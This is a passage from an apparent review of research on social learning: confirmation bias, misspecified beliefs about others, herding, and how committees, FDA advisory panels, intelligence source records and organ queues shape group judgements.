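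Suppose everyone has the same accurate hospital data, and the second community has 90% of the influence over beliefs. If people share only beliefs, everyone wrongly rejects the vaccine. If they also share interpretations, and the first community has 90% of the influence over those, everyone accepts it. The second community still leads opinion, but it now judges its evidence by a more reasonable standard. If both kinds of influence are reversed, everyone correctly accepts the vaccine when people share only beliefs, but wrongly rejects it when they also share interpretations.

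Sharing interpretations can't help and may do harm if each community's expectations of a working vaccine already match what its own hospitals report. Suppose a vaccine is effective, and vaccinated people make up 50% of severe cases in one region and 5% in another, as each region expects. If the first region adopts the second's expectation, it will see its own data as evidence that the vaccine has failed. If the first region also has most of the influence over beliefs, both regions will reject the vaccine.

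In the model, people change their interpretations only through conversation, so a community that expects 5% of severe cases to be among the vaccinated never questions that figure, even after seeing 40% year after year. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that some misreadings might correct themselves if interpretations responded to data. Their results also describe what happens in the long run, and the two communities are an illustration whose numbers are not based on survey evidence.

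### Evidence of confirmation bias

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). As Rabin and Schrag describe it, 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it judged studies of whether it deters crime. Supporters reported that the studies had made them more favourable to it, and opponents reported becoming less so. A different prior can't explain this, because someone who thinks a study unreliable should still move a little towards its conclusion, not away from it. However, the students estimated their own changes of mind, which is weaker evidence than measuring their views before and after.

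Plous repeated the test in 1991 with arguments about nuclear accidents. After reading the same material, 54% of supporters of nuclear technology became more supportive and 7% became less so. Among opponents, 45% became more opposed and 7% became less so. The rest reported no change, and overall nearly half of supporters and more than half of opponents did not polarise. Later studies by Corner and colleagues and by Shamon and colleagues suggest that people who rate arguments for their own side as stronger don't always end up with more extreme views.

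Other experiments gave people a first impression instead of selecting those who already had strong opinions. Darley and Gross showed 70 students a video of a nine-year-old girl in either a prosperous or a poor neighbourhood. Students who then rated her reading placed it at a grade level of 4.29 on average if they had seen the prosperous neighbourhood and 3.90 if they had seen the poor one. Others also watched her answer questions with mixed success before rating her. The gap between the two neighbourhoods was larger in their ratings, although they had all seen the same performance. In an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, almost two thirds of participants made choices that fit a model in which people have limited memory and interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already believe.

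Some apparent confirmation bias may arise because people decide to stop paying attention to new information. Bruner and Potter slowly brought blurred pictures into focus for about 90 people. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred picture eventually recognised it, compared with more than half of those who began with a slightly blurred one. Rabin and Schrag point out that people might behave this way without misreading anything, if they have formed a view and no longer find new information worth their attention.

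Evidence from groups is mixed. Cremin cites an experiment by Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) in which people learned much less from one another when the researchers made political allegiance more prominent. But Mercier and Claidière (2022) found that discussion in large groups improved answers to mathematical and factual problems, compared with combining the answers people had given beforehand.

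The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that confirmation bias is one reason why discussion works. People on each side of a disagreement look for arguments for their own view and flaws in the other, so together they search more thoroughly than if everyone tried to be impartial. This holds only if people disagree at the start and recognise a good argument when an opponent makes one. The second condition is easier to meet in mathematics, where people can check a proof once someone has found it, than in politics, where there is often no such check.

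Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, simulated discussions among people who overrate arguments for their own side. Whether the bias helped a group find the truth depended on how strong it was among those who held each view. Small groups were also more likely to end up right than large ones, the reverse of what happens when people vote independently. Mercier and Claidière's result therefore shows that discussion can help, but not that bias is the reason. Testing that would require comparing groups with equally knowledgeable members but different levels of bias.

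## Wrong assumptions about other people

The second community in the vaccine example became certain of a falsehood because it expected the wrong hospital figures. People can make the same kind of mistake about one another. A doctor who sees a colleague prescribe a treatment can learn about the treatment only by making assumptions about the colleague, such as how much he worries about side effects and whether she would have heard if he had decided against it. If these assumptions are wrong, she can draw the wrong conclusion from his choice even if she reads her own patients' records correctly.

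Economists call a person's model misspecified when its assumptions rule out the process that actually produced the evidence. Even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly, more data only brings her closer to whichever of the possibilities she considers fits the evidence best. Eyster and Rabin's naive people have a misspecified model of how others reason, and condescending people have a misspecified model of how good others' signals are. People can also be wrong about what others want or whose choices those others see.

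### Misjudging what others want

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study a large population in which each person gets one private signal at the start. In every later round, each person chooses between two options and then sees the latest choice of someone she meets at random. She doesn't find out how her own choices turned out. Tastes differ, so two people with the same belief may choose differently. If everyone knows how tastes vary across the population, they all eventually learn the truth.

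Suppose a treatment's benefit lies between 0 and 100, and each doctor prescribes it if she thinks the benefit exceeds her personal cutoff, which is high if she fears side effects. The cutoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, but all the doctors believe the mean is 51. The error is small, because they misjudge the share of colleagues below any given cutoff by at most two percentage points.

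Suppose the true benefit is 30, and the doctors' first choices, which rest on their own signals, lead everyone to estimate it at roughly 30. They then expect 14.7% of doctors to prescribe, but 15.9% do, so they conclude that the benefit must be 31. With that belief, they expect 15.9% to prescribe, but 17.1% do, so they raise their estimate to 32. The estimate rises by one point each round until it reaches 100, whatever the true benefit is.

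This happens because the doctors have come to rely on one another. The treatment now affects the share who prescribe only through what doctors believe, which Frick and colleagues call decoupling. If a doctor instead judged the treatment by a steady flow of her own patients' results and misread each by one point, her estimate would end up one point off. In the model, people who are slightly wrong about the accuracy of the first private signals still end up close to the truth if they are right about tastes. But Frick and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error about tastes can make everyone certain of any point on the scale, whatever the truth.

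The type of error determines where beliefs end up. If the doctors have the right mean but think the standard deviation is 19, the gap between their estimate and 50 shrinks by 5% a round, so they all end up certain that the benefit is 50. They then expect half of their colleagues to prescribe, and half do, so nothing they see contradicts their assumptions.

The one-point steps come from a simplified version of the model, in which doctors see everybody's choices in each round and respond only to the latest. In the full model, they give about equal weight to every choice they have seen, and the drift is far slower. With the mean wrong by one point, multiplying the number of rounds by ten adds only about 2.3 points to the estimate, so no real group would last long enough for it to reach 100. With the mean wrong by ten points, the estimate would rise from 30 to about 57 between the hundredth round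 and the thousandth. The theorem's collapse under tiny errors therefore happens only in the very long run, but larger errors can do harm much sooner.

### Why small errors don't always matter

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, reach the opposite conclusion about small errors, though their model differs in several ways. In it, people choose one after another and may misjudge their own signals, other people's tastes or other people's reasoning. If people's assumptions are close enough to the truth, they all learn which state is true.

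| Premise | Small errors can ruin learning | Learning survives small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Any point on a scale | Two |
| What people see | The choices of people they meet at random | All earlier choices |
| Who acts only on their own evidence | Nobody, after the first round | Some people, and everyone knows it |

The number of possible states matters. If the doctors knew that the benefit was either 30 or 70, seeing 15.9% of colleagues prescribe instead of 14.7% wouldn't change their minds, because they would expect 83% if the benefit were 70. Frick and colleagues prove that people still learn despite small enough errors whenever the list of possible states is finite, although the tolerable error shrinks as the list grows. But they also report that, if everyone sees all earlier choices, tiny errors about tastes can ruin learning even with a finite list. The people in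 Bohren and Hauser's model see all earlier choices and still learn, so having only two states can't explain why they do.

People who act only on their own evidence provide this protection. Their choices depend directly on the state, however sure everyone else becomes, so they keep adding new evidence to the record. Frick and colleagues similarly find that small errors would have small effects in their model if people received a new private signal in every round.

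This gives more protection when more evidence enters. Suppose the true benefit is 50, and the doctors again think the mean cutoff is 51. One doctor in ten ignores her colleagues and knows the benefit exactly from her own patients. The other doctors, who know how common such colleagues are, settle on an estimate of about 59. If only one doctor in fifty is like this, the others settle on 77, and if none are, the estimate goes to 100.

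A few well-informed people can also help. In Frick and colleagues' model, people who know the true distribution of tastes, and exactly how many others are mistaken about it, learn the truth. Their choices then keep the others' beliefs close to the truth. But if they misjudge the number of mistaken people even slightly, some small error about tastes can make everyone, including them, certain of the same falsehood.

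A group can make large errors even when it keeps getting fresh evidence. Bohren and Hauser describe a case where some people slant all evidence towards one state and nobody realises it. Suppose the treatment doesn't work, the doctors' evidence is a score between 0 and 1, as before, and one in ten acts only on her own score. Half of the doctors read their scores as too favourable to the treatment, and the other half read theirs correctly but think everyone else does too. By Bohren and Hauser's formula, the outcome depends on how sure the biased doctors are that the treatment works after a score of 0.5, which should leave them undecided. If they are less than about 75% sure, everyone learns the truth. Between 75% and 82%, beliefs never settle. Above 82%, everyone becomes certain that the treatment works, including the doctors who read their own evidence correctly. If 80% of the doctors are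 unbiased, the group learns the truth however strong the others' bias.

Evidence that always depends on the truth may also fail to protect people from their wrong assumptions when two explanations fit it equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes a single person who may blame either herself or her circumstances. An arbitrarily small error in her assumptions changes which she ends up believing, even though new data keep arriving.

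### Choices that stay out of sight

Someone who judges others' tastes correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion if she sees an unrepresentative sample of their choices. Suppose a website shows 90% of purchases and 30% of refusals, and a visitor sees 90 purchases and 30 refusals. A naive visitor infers that 75% of people approve of the product. But there were actually 100 purchases and 100 refusals, so people were evenly split.

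Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves that people who know the display rates can correct for them by dividing each count by its rate. This correction lets the group learn the truth if the rates are constant and people's own evidence is occasionally strong enough to overturn any opinion. The method works even if the site never shows refusals, because a reader who knows that 200 people made a choice can estimate the number of purchases and subtract it from 200.

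If the site identifies people, a missing record is also evidence. Suppose a reader knows that Ben visited the site but sees no choice from him, and she initially thinks he was equally likely to buy or refuse. The site hides 70% of refusals and 10% of purchases, so she should be 87.5% sure that he refused.

A small error about the rates usually has a small effect on such calculations. If the reader thinks the site shows 27% of refusals when it actually shows 30%, she estimates that 47% of people approve, instead of 50%. Zhao nevertheless constructs a case in which small errors prevent the group from fully learning. The site shows 99% of purchases and no refusals, but people think it shows every purchase. When the site fails to show the latest purchase, the next person is certain that the previous person refused. She reasons that only strong unfavourable evidence would have made someone refuse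 after so many purchases, so her belief that the product is good falls to 50% or lower. She then refuses if her own evidence is unfavourable.

If the product is good and the evidence is again a score between 0 and 1, a quarter of people have unfavourable evidence, so at least 0.25% of people choose wrongly, however long the line becomes. Learning fails in the strict sense, because the error rate never reaches zero. But this minimum is only a quarter of the one-point error about the display rate, and the failure is much milder than becoming certain of something false. The example also depends on people treating a gap as conclusive, which nobody would do if they knew that the site hid some purchases. Zhao leaves open whether people would still learn under any particular display rule if their errors were small enough.

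The damage can be worse when people rely almost entirely on one another. Frick and colleagues extend their model to cases where one choice is less visible than the other. If refusals are harder to see and people slightly underestimate how much harder, they keep seeing fewer refusals than they expect. They take this as evidence that the product is better than they thought, and end up certain that it is as good as it could be.

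### Assuming that others are like oneself

People often overestimate how much others share their tastes, which psychologists call the false consensus effect and economists call taste projection. Suppose half of the doctors are bold, with an average cutoff of 40, and half are cautious, with an average cutoff of 60, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. Doctors in each group think that all doctors are like those in their own group. The true benefit is 50, and half of all doctors prescribe at first.

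The bold doctors conclude that the benefit is only 40, because half of people like them would prescribe at that benefit. By the same reasoning, the cautious doctors conclude that it is 60. From then on, half of each group prescribes, which is what both groups expect to see. The two groups can watch one another indefinitely and still disagree by 20 points, and the doctors who are keener to prescribe think the treatment is less beneficial. Bohren and Hauser report that Gagnon-Bartsch (2016) found that taste projection can cause permanent disagreement of this kind, or beliefs that never settle. The opposite error, pluralistic ignorance, is underestimating how many others share one's tastes or way of thinking.

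Frick and colleagues find that people's average belief about the state can be far from the truth even when each person is only slightly wrong about others' tastes and these errors cancel out across people.

A person may also have only a rough idea of how others choose. Guarino and Jehiel (2013), in *Social Learning with Coarse Inference*, study people who know how often each choice occurs overall in each state, but not how it depends on what the chooser had seen. For example, a doctor might know that colleagues prescribe a treatment 80% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. She would add 0.69 to her log-odds that the treatment works for each prescription, whether its prescriber chose first or tenth.

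When people can choose only from a few options, this way of reasoning leaves the group inefficient in the long run, even if some private signals are extremely strong. When people can choose any point on a scale, they give early signals too much weight but eventually learn the truth. The naive people in Eyster and Rabin's model, who also announce exact beliefs, can instead become certain of something false.

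People may even assume that others know something when nobody does. *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2026) studies a line of people whose signals may all be pure noise. Informative signals follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +1 or −1 depending on the state, while noise is centred on 0. If the noise has a variance below 1, signals strong enough to break a consensus are so rare that people can agree permanently on a choice with no evidence behind it. An onlooker who sees only the choices can't tell this from a consensus based on evidence. If the noise has a variance above 1, people keep switching between the two choices, and the onlooker eventually realises that nobody in the line knows anything.

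### How realistic the fragile cases are

There is good evidence that people misjudge one another. Frick and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimate wealth inequality and overestimate how polarised political attitudes are, as well as Ross, Greene and House (1977), who found that people's own characteristics are linked to what they believe about others'. Zhao cites work by Li and Hitt (2008) and by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) on how selection in online reviews can distort what later customers learn. These studies show that the errors exist, but they don't follow a group over time to see whether such errors make it certain of something false.

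The most fragile case requires people to rely almost entirely on others' choices for a very long time and never question their assumptions about those people. Most groups get more new evidence than that, such as whether patients recover or customers return faulty products. Many participants in the cascade and network experiments also followed their own signals when they should have followed other people, so their choices kept adding new evidence.

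Frick and colleagues' model fits best when results take years to appear, as with the long-term health effects of a new food or the quality of a politician who hasn't yet held office. They also apply it to fake recommendations. If buyers underestimate even slightly how many recommendations are fake, they eventually become certain that the product is of the highest possible quality. People who buy a bad mattress because of fake reviews will find out within weeks and can warn others, but those who buy a supplement that is supposed to prevent dementia may never learn whether it works, so their purchases add little evidence that could correct the mistake.

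## Designing committees and organisations

A committee can't choose how its members reason, but it can set rules about who sees whose opinion, and when. The order of speaking matters, for example. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each have an estimate of how many patients recover on a new treatment, and they speak in that order. After each one speaks, the other two move halfway towards the speaker's figure. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* models meetings this way. By the time Ben speaks, half of his figure comes from Ada, and by the time Cleo speaks, her figure contains parts of both. After one round, the average of their estimates gives Ada's first opinion a weight of 54%, Ben's 29% and Cleo's 17%. If their evidence was equally good, this average is only as accurate as the average of about 2.5 independent estimates, instead of 3.

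### Estimating before talking

The simplest way to remove Ada's advantage is to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the 1950s. Each member privately sends a facilitator an estimate, often with reasons, then revises it after reading the facilitator's anonymous summary of the group's responses. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the median or average as the group's answer. In the estimate-talk-estimate method, members write down an estimate, discuss the question openly and then write a second estimate in private.

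Both methods guard against cascades because they collect each person's estimate before anyone can copy. They also make it harder to wait for somebody else's answer, although an inattentive member can still guess. Delphi's anonymity stops people from deferring to rank, but it also hides who knows the subject best.

Most of the gain in accuracy from sharing estimates seems to come from the first revision. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions and revised their guesses twice. The median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision and to 9.8 after the second. This fits the argument that people should average their estimates only once, because later rounds mostly repeat the same information. The form of the feedback matters less. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social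 information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports similar gains in accuracy whether people saw all the estimates or only their average.

### Whether discussion makes a crowd more accurate

Two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether seeing other people's estimates makes a group more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let them revise their answers several times. Students saw either no other answers, the group's average or every estimate. Among those who saw others' answers, estimates converged but their average didn't become reliably more accurate, so the narrower range gave a false impression of certainty. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) ran a larger experiment with groups of 40. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average moved closer to the truth.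 When one person was linked to everybody else, the average moved towards that person's opinion and often became less accurate.

Part of the explanation is that a group's average doesn't change when everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. Suppose five doctors estimate how many patients in a thousand will have a side effect. They say 20, 25, 30, 45 and 130, which average 50, and the true number is 30. If each doctor moves halfway towards the average, it stays at 50. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) similarly finds, in a model, that showing people only the average doesn't directly change the crowd's accuracy.

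The average changes only if some people move a larger fraction of the way towards it than others. If the doctor who said 130 adopts the average and the others move a quarter of the way, the new average is 38. If the doctor who said 130 moves a quarter of the way and the others adopt the average, it is 62. Becker and his co-authors found that people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, which is why their evenly connected groups improved. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this tendency by relying on people who resist others' estimates. The risk is that some people resist out of stubbornness, as people with confirmation bias do.

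Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, add that the best structure depends on how the first estimates are spread. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence over the group's answer. If that person has a third of the influence in the example above, and all five doctors, including that one, share the rest equally, the answer falls between 40 and 48 in four cases out of five. These answers are all closer to the truth than 50. In the fifth case, the doctor who said 130 has the extra influence, and the answer is 77. Concentrating influence therefore usually helps when a few huge overestimates distort the average, but it makes the worst case worse. In this example, it also raises the average squared error from 400 to 586. Taking the median of the first estimates would have given the correct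 answer, 30, without any discussion.

Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments, including the two above, with 2,885 people and 54 questions. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first estimates had a long tail of high values. In that case, groups with concentrated influence did better, while evenly connected groups did better when the first estimates were spread symmetrically. The analysis covers only numerical estimates and assumes that any interaction concentrates influence, even among people with equal numbers of contacts.

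A committee can't know in advance how far its average estimate is from the truth, but estimates on similar questions tend to be distributed in similar ways. A group that forecasts costs every month could therefore check whether discussion improved its past forecasts.

### Voting at once or one by one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and devices. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman asked a Dr Katona to start. Dr Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one".

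The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched its advisory committees to simultaneous voting in August 2007. *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (FDA, 2008) gives the risk of "momentum" as a reason and cites Banerjee's model of herding. It recommends that the chair draw out everyone's views and make sure members understand the question before the vote. Members should then vote simultaneously, without discussion during the vote. Afterwards, the committee reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their choices. The FDA considers secret ballots generally unsuitable because the public should know what each expert thinks.

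Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change from sequential to simultaneous voting. The share of unanimous results fell from 48% to 29%. They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, which would have gone the other way if the member had not seen the earlier votes. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular members (55% against 38%). They also estimate that simultaneous voting leads to more accurate assessments. The advantage is greatest when members' own information is poor, and it is larger if members treat every earlier vote as an independent opinion.

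*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* explains the change differently. A member who expects to see how others vote has less reason to question them beforehand, just as Ben had no reason to buy a signal when he could copy Ada. The study compares transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the change, members shared the speaking time more equally, and the share of questions addressed to another member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics, measured by how widely the words members used varied in meaning. This broader discussion accounts for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes.

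Together, the two explanations account for more than the whole difference in unanimous votes. Newham and Midjord's model has no discussion stage, and in their simulations herding alone raises the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 17 percentage points, out of an actual difference of 19. If *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* is right, herding explains less than half of the difference. All the committees changed their rule at once, so neither study has a comparison group that kept the old one.

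The second study also followed what happened to the drugs. A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest safety warning.

| Outcome | Votes in turn | Votes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that committees recommended for approval | 67% | 72% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn for safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |
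| Drugs approved with a boxed warning that later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 | 14 of 77 |

Committees didn't achieve these results by rejecting more drugs. But there has been less time for problems with recently approved drugs to emerge, and after allowing for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings is statistically clear. The figure for withdrawals is based on 11 drugs. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest over the same period. The study controls for these conflicts but may have missed other changes. Regulatory Focus (2018) compared 37 medical device panels held before their voting rule changed with 52 held after, and found that the votes had not become more evenly split.

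Simultaneous voting doesn't prevent people from influencing one another before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on heart devices whose members spoke in seating order. Those who spoke later were more often in the losing minority, whether members voted one at a time or simultaneously. If late speakers had followed the others, they should have been in the minority less often. Perhaps early speakers had won over their colleagues before the late speakers could make their case. However, the study leaves out unanimous votes, in which herding would be strongest.

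Publishing each member's vote can also make large committees too cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers members who care about having personally voted for the right option as well as about the committee's decision. One member's vote decides the result only when the others split evenly. If each member votes on a signal that is right 70% of the time, this happens in about 10% of decisions in a committee of eleven and about one in 77,000 in a committee of 101. A member of the larger committee who would hate to have endorsed a harmful drug can therefore vote against it with almost no risk of changing the decision, even if her evidence slightly favours approval. If many members do this, the committee rejects good drugs.

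The FDA held 14 advisory meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026). BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026) quotes analysts who attribute the drop largely to a September 2025 decision to phase out meetings on individual drugs. In September 2026, the agency began recruiting new advisory committee members nationwide.

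### Facts that only one member knows

Independent private votes can still give the wrong answer if the evidence is badly distributed. Suppose four facts favour the old treatment and six equally important facts favour the new one. Ada, Ben and Cleo all know the four facts about the old treatment, but each knows only two of the facts about the new one, with no overlap. Each counts four against two and votes for the old treatment, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. Psychologists call this distribution of evidence a hidden profile.

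Discussion should solve the problem, but it often doesn't. If each doctor mentions any fact she knows with probability 0.3, a fact that all three know comes up with probability

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

while a fact that only one doctor knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the doctors will hear 2.6 facts in favour of the old treatment and 1.8 in favour of the new one. Social pressure adds to this, because people appear more competent when they say things that others can confirm.

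Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss information their members already share. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. In a hidden profile, members can find the best option only by pooling facts that they don't all have. Groups mentioned far more shared than unshared facts, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

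A committee can ask members in advance to list what they know, or make each responsible for one part of the evidence. It can also have them examine the raw data together, since people may give more weight to evidence they helped to obtain. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* recommends sharing information but holding back judgements until the vote. Asking for opinions first risks setting off a cascade, but without any discussion, facts known to only some members stay hidden. These measures take time, and longer lists of facts are harder for inattentive members to absorb.

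### Recording where a claim came from

When members do share what they know, they may count the same evidence twice. In intelligence work, circular reporting means that a claim returns to its origin by another route and looks like confirmation. Suppose one agency has an informant whose reports are right 70% of the time. The agency passes a report to a second agency, which passes it to a third without naming the source, and the third sends it back to the first. If the first agency mistakes this for an independent report, its confidence rises from 70% to 84.5%. If it then passes on its new confidence and makes the same mistake when that returns, it becomes 97% sure, although all the evidence comes from one informant.

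Repetition can do similar damage without a loop. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories that all came from one informant in Germany, code-named Curveball. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had relied on him almost entirely for this claim and that he had made it up. Another informant seemed to support the claim, but military intelligence had already judged this second man a fabricator, and nobody had withdrawn his report.

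A source record gives each original piece of evidence a label that stays with it whenever somebody repeats it. Before adding up the evidence, the committee groups the reports by label and counts each group once. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the committee can find every conclusion that depends on it. Since 2007, a directive has required US intelligence analysts to cite the sources behind the assessments they circulate. A code number can show that two reports have the same origin without identifying the informant.

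In the Treasure Hunt experiment, students who could name their sources showed little sign of double counting, but claims rarely travelled more than two steps. Source labels also miss overlaps that nobody recorded, so two specialists who formed their views from the same journal would appear as separate sources. Labels don't help members who don't read them, and they can worsen prior bias, since a person who dislikes a conclusion can look for a source to dismiss.

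### Keeping some people uninformed for a time

If people must act one after another, an organisation can let the first few decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Suppose the first five doctors in the earlier example decide separately, and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. As before, signals are right 70% of the time, and a doctor whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin. The sixth doctor is then right 84% of the time instead of 75%, and the herd that eventually forms is right 86% of the time.

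The first two doctors lose no accuracy under this rule, since they would have been right 70% of the time anyway. The third, fourth and fifth each lose four or five percentage points. They would each rather look at the earlier choices, so the rule needs enforcing. A hospital might do this by releasing prescription figures a few months late, though the delay is harmful if a treatment is dangerous. An organisation that needs only one collective decision does better to have all eleven vote privately, which gives the right answer 92% of the time.

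People in experiments already favour their own signals, so real groups would gain less than this calculation implies. The network experiment whose central member received no signal suggests a different use of the idea, in which a chair with no opinion of her own collects everyone else's opinions.

Limiting contact makes sense when people are trying to establish a fact and would otherwise count the same evidence repeatedly. If a group only needs to act together, more contact can help. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, prove this for a coordination game in which people make errors. Each added link makes the group more likely to agree on the better action, and a given number of links works best when spread evenly.

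### A rule that survives errors and bad participants

Repeated averaging is easy to sabotage. If one person in a connected network never changes her opinion and everyone else follows the DeGroot rule, they all eventually adopt her opinion. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, call such a person a bot and propose a variant of the rule that limits the damage, known as the granular DeGroot rule. Each person compares her own opinion x with y, the average of her neighbours' opinions, and allows a margin ε:

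- if x is within ε of y, she keeps x
- if x is higher than that, she moves down to y + ε
- if x is lower than that, she moves up to y − ε

Suppose doctors have offices along a corridor and each talks only to those next door. The one in the first office is a bot that always says 100% of patients recover, and the rest start out thinking 50% do. Under the DeGroot rule, everyone ends up at 100%. If doctors instead adjust only until they are within two points of their neighbours' average, the four nearest the bot settle at 82%, 68%, 58% and 52%, and the rest stay at 50%. Each doctor passes on slightly less of the bot's influence than she receives, so it dies out.

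The margin also keeps small mishearings from adding up. When Ada always heard Ben's figure as one point too high, their estimates rose week after week. With a margin of two points, both would stay at 50%. Amir and colleagues prove that, with a small enough margin, nearly everyone in a very large network ends up close to the truth with high probability. This holds even if the network contains a limited number of bots and everyone else mishears by up to 90% of the margin.

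The proof requires that nobody has more than a fixed number of contacts and that the number of people within a given number of steps doesn't grow too fast. A corridor or a grid of offices meets these conditions, but a network that branches at every step doesn't. The theorem is of little use to a small committee, where everyone is close to the bot. If eleven doctors all hear one another and one of them always says 100%, a margin of two points lets the other ten drift from 50% to 80%. A margin of five points would keep them at 50%, but they would then also ignore a colleague who said 100% because of excellent evidence. People in network experiments already change their minds too rarely, and a margin would make this worse.

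### Paying people to pay attention

None of these procedures helps if members never study the question. An organisation can't see how hard a member has thought, but it can pay her according to whether she is right. Suppose a doctor has to spend effort worth $10 to her to become 70% sure. Under the entropy cost of attention, she will do this if being right pays her about $103 more than being wrong. The organisation could offer her a bet that pays her $41 if she is right and takes $62 from her if she is wrong. If she studies, she earns about $10 on average, which just covers her effort. If she only guesses, she loses about $11 on average, so the bet doesn't attract people who won't study.

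A prediction market offers many such bets at once. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price shows how likely the traders think it is. *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds* proves that prediction markets obtain information at the lowest possible cost if people care only about their average earnings. If they dislike risk, no payment scheme comes close to that cost. The doctor above would want extra money for a bet that loses her $62 three times in ten. Spreading the work over a large crowd, with each person contributing very little, doesn't solve the problem, because the organisation still can't see who has studied, and each person knows things about her own evidence that it doesn't.

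People may also respond less to pay than the theory assumes. In the ball-counting experiment from *Attention and Social Learning*, paying 25 times as much for a correct answer raised accuracy by only six percentage points. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* finds that rewarding people for their own accuracy can even harm the group, because it makes them conform more, much as the doctors in the line did.

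## Designing public information and platforms

Someone usually controls what a country's voters, the patients on a transplant list or the users of a music site see and when they see it. That person or organization can limit how far mistakes in the first few choices spread, even though it cannot make everyone write down a choice before learning what others chose, as a committee can.

### Early votes and early refusals

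American political parties choose their presidential candidates in state elections, called primaries, that take place over several months. Voters in late states know who won the early primaries. They may conclude that the winner is a good candidate, but they may also enjoy backing a winner, or see more of a candidate whose victories bring in money and news coverage.

Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used daily polls to try to isolate learning in the 2004 Democratic contest. In their model, candidates gain momentum only by doing better than expected, because an expected win gives voters no new information. An expected win should still attract people who want to be on the winning side. John Kerry took votes from Howard Dean after surprising early wins, and Knight and Schiff estimate that early voters had up to five times as much influence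 as late ones. But surprises also attract donors and journalists, so this method doesn't completely separate learning from publicity.

Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) describes a study of the 2016 primaries by Josh Clinton, Andrew Engelhardt and Marc Trussler, which found almost no momentum effect. In more than 325,000 interviews, support for the candidates changed no more after nearly every primary than on ordinary days. Candidates who won several states in a row usually did so because those states had similar voters. Most people already had a favourite before the first state voted, so they learned little from the results.

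A party that worries about early voters' influence could hold every primary on the same day. *Learning and Coordination in the Presidential Primary System* points out that similar candidates can then split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters want a moderate but divide evenly between two moderate candidates, so a rival with 40% wins everywhere. If some states vote early, moderate voters in later states can unite behind whichever of the two did better. But they may unite behind the worse candidate.

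Organ queues make it easier to isolate learning from other influences. When a donated kidney becomes available in the United States, patients receive the offer one at a time, in an order set by published rules. A patient who gets an offer knows that everyone ahead of her refused. Patients have little chance to talk to one another, and fashion does not influence their decision to accept.

Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied 9,384 decisions about 275 kidneys in Texas. Her most striking evidence, from 58 pairs of kidneys that each came from a single donor, is weaker than it looks. On average, the 30th patient in the queue accepted one kidney and the 45th accepted the other, but Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted first, so luck alone would produce a gap. If each patient in a queue of 77 accepted with the average probability of 2.9%, two kidneys that were both accepted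 would end up about 22 places apart on average.

Zhang's statistical models give better evidence that patients learn from earlier refusals. After she allowed for the recorded characteristics of patients and kidneys, each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by 1.4%, so thirty refusals lowered them by about a third. A model in which patients had private information and learned from refusals also fitted much better than one in which all patients knew about problems with a kidney that were missing from the data.

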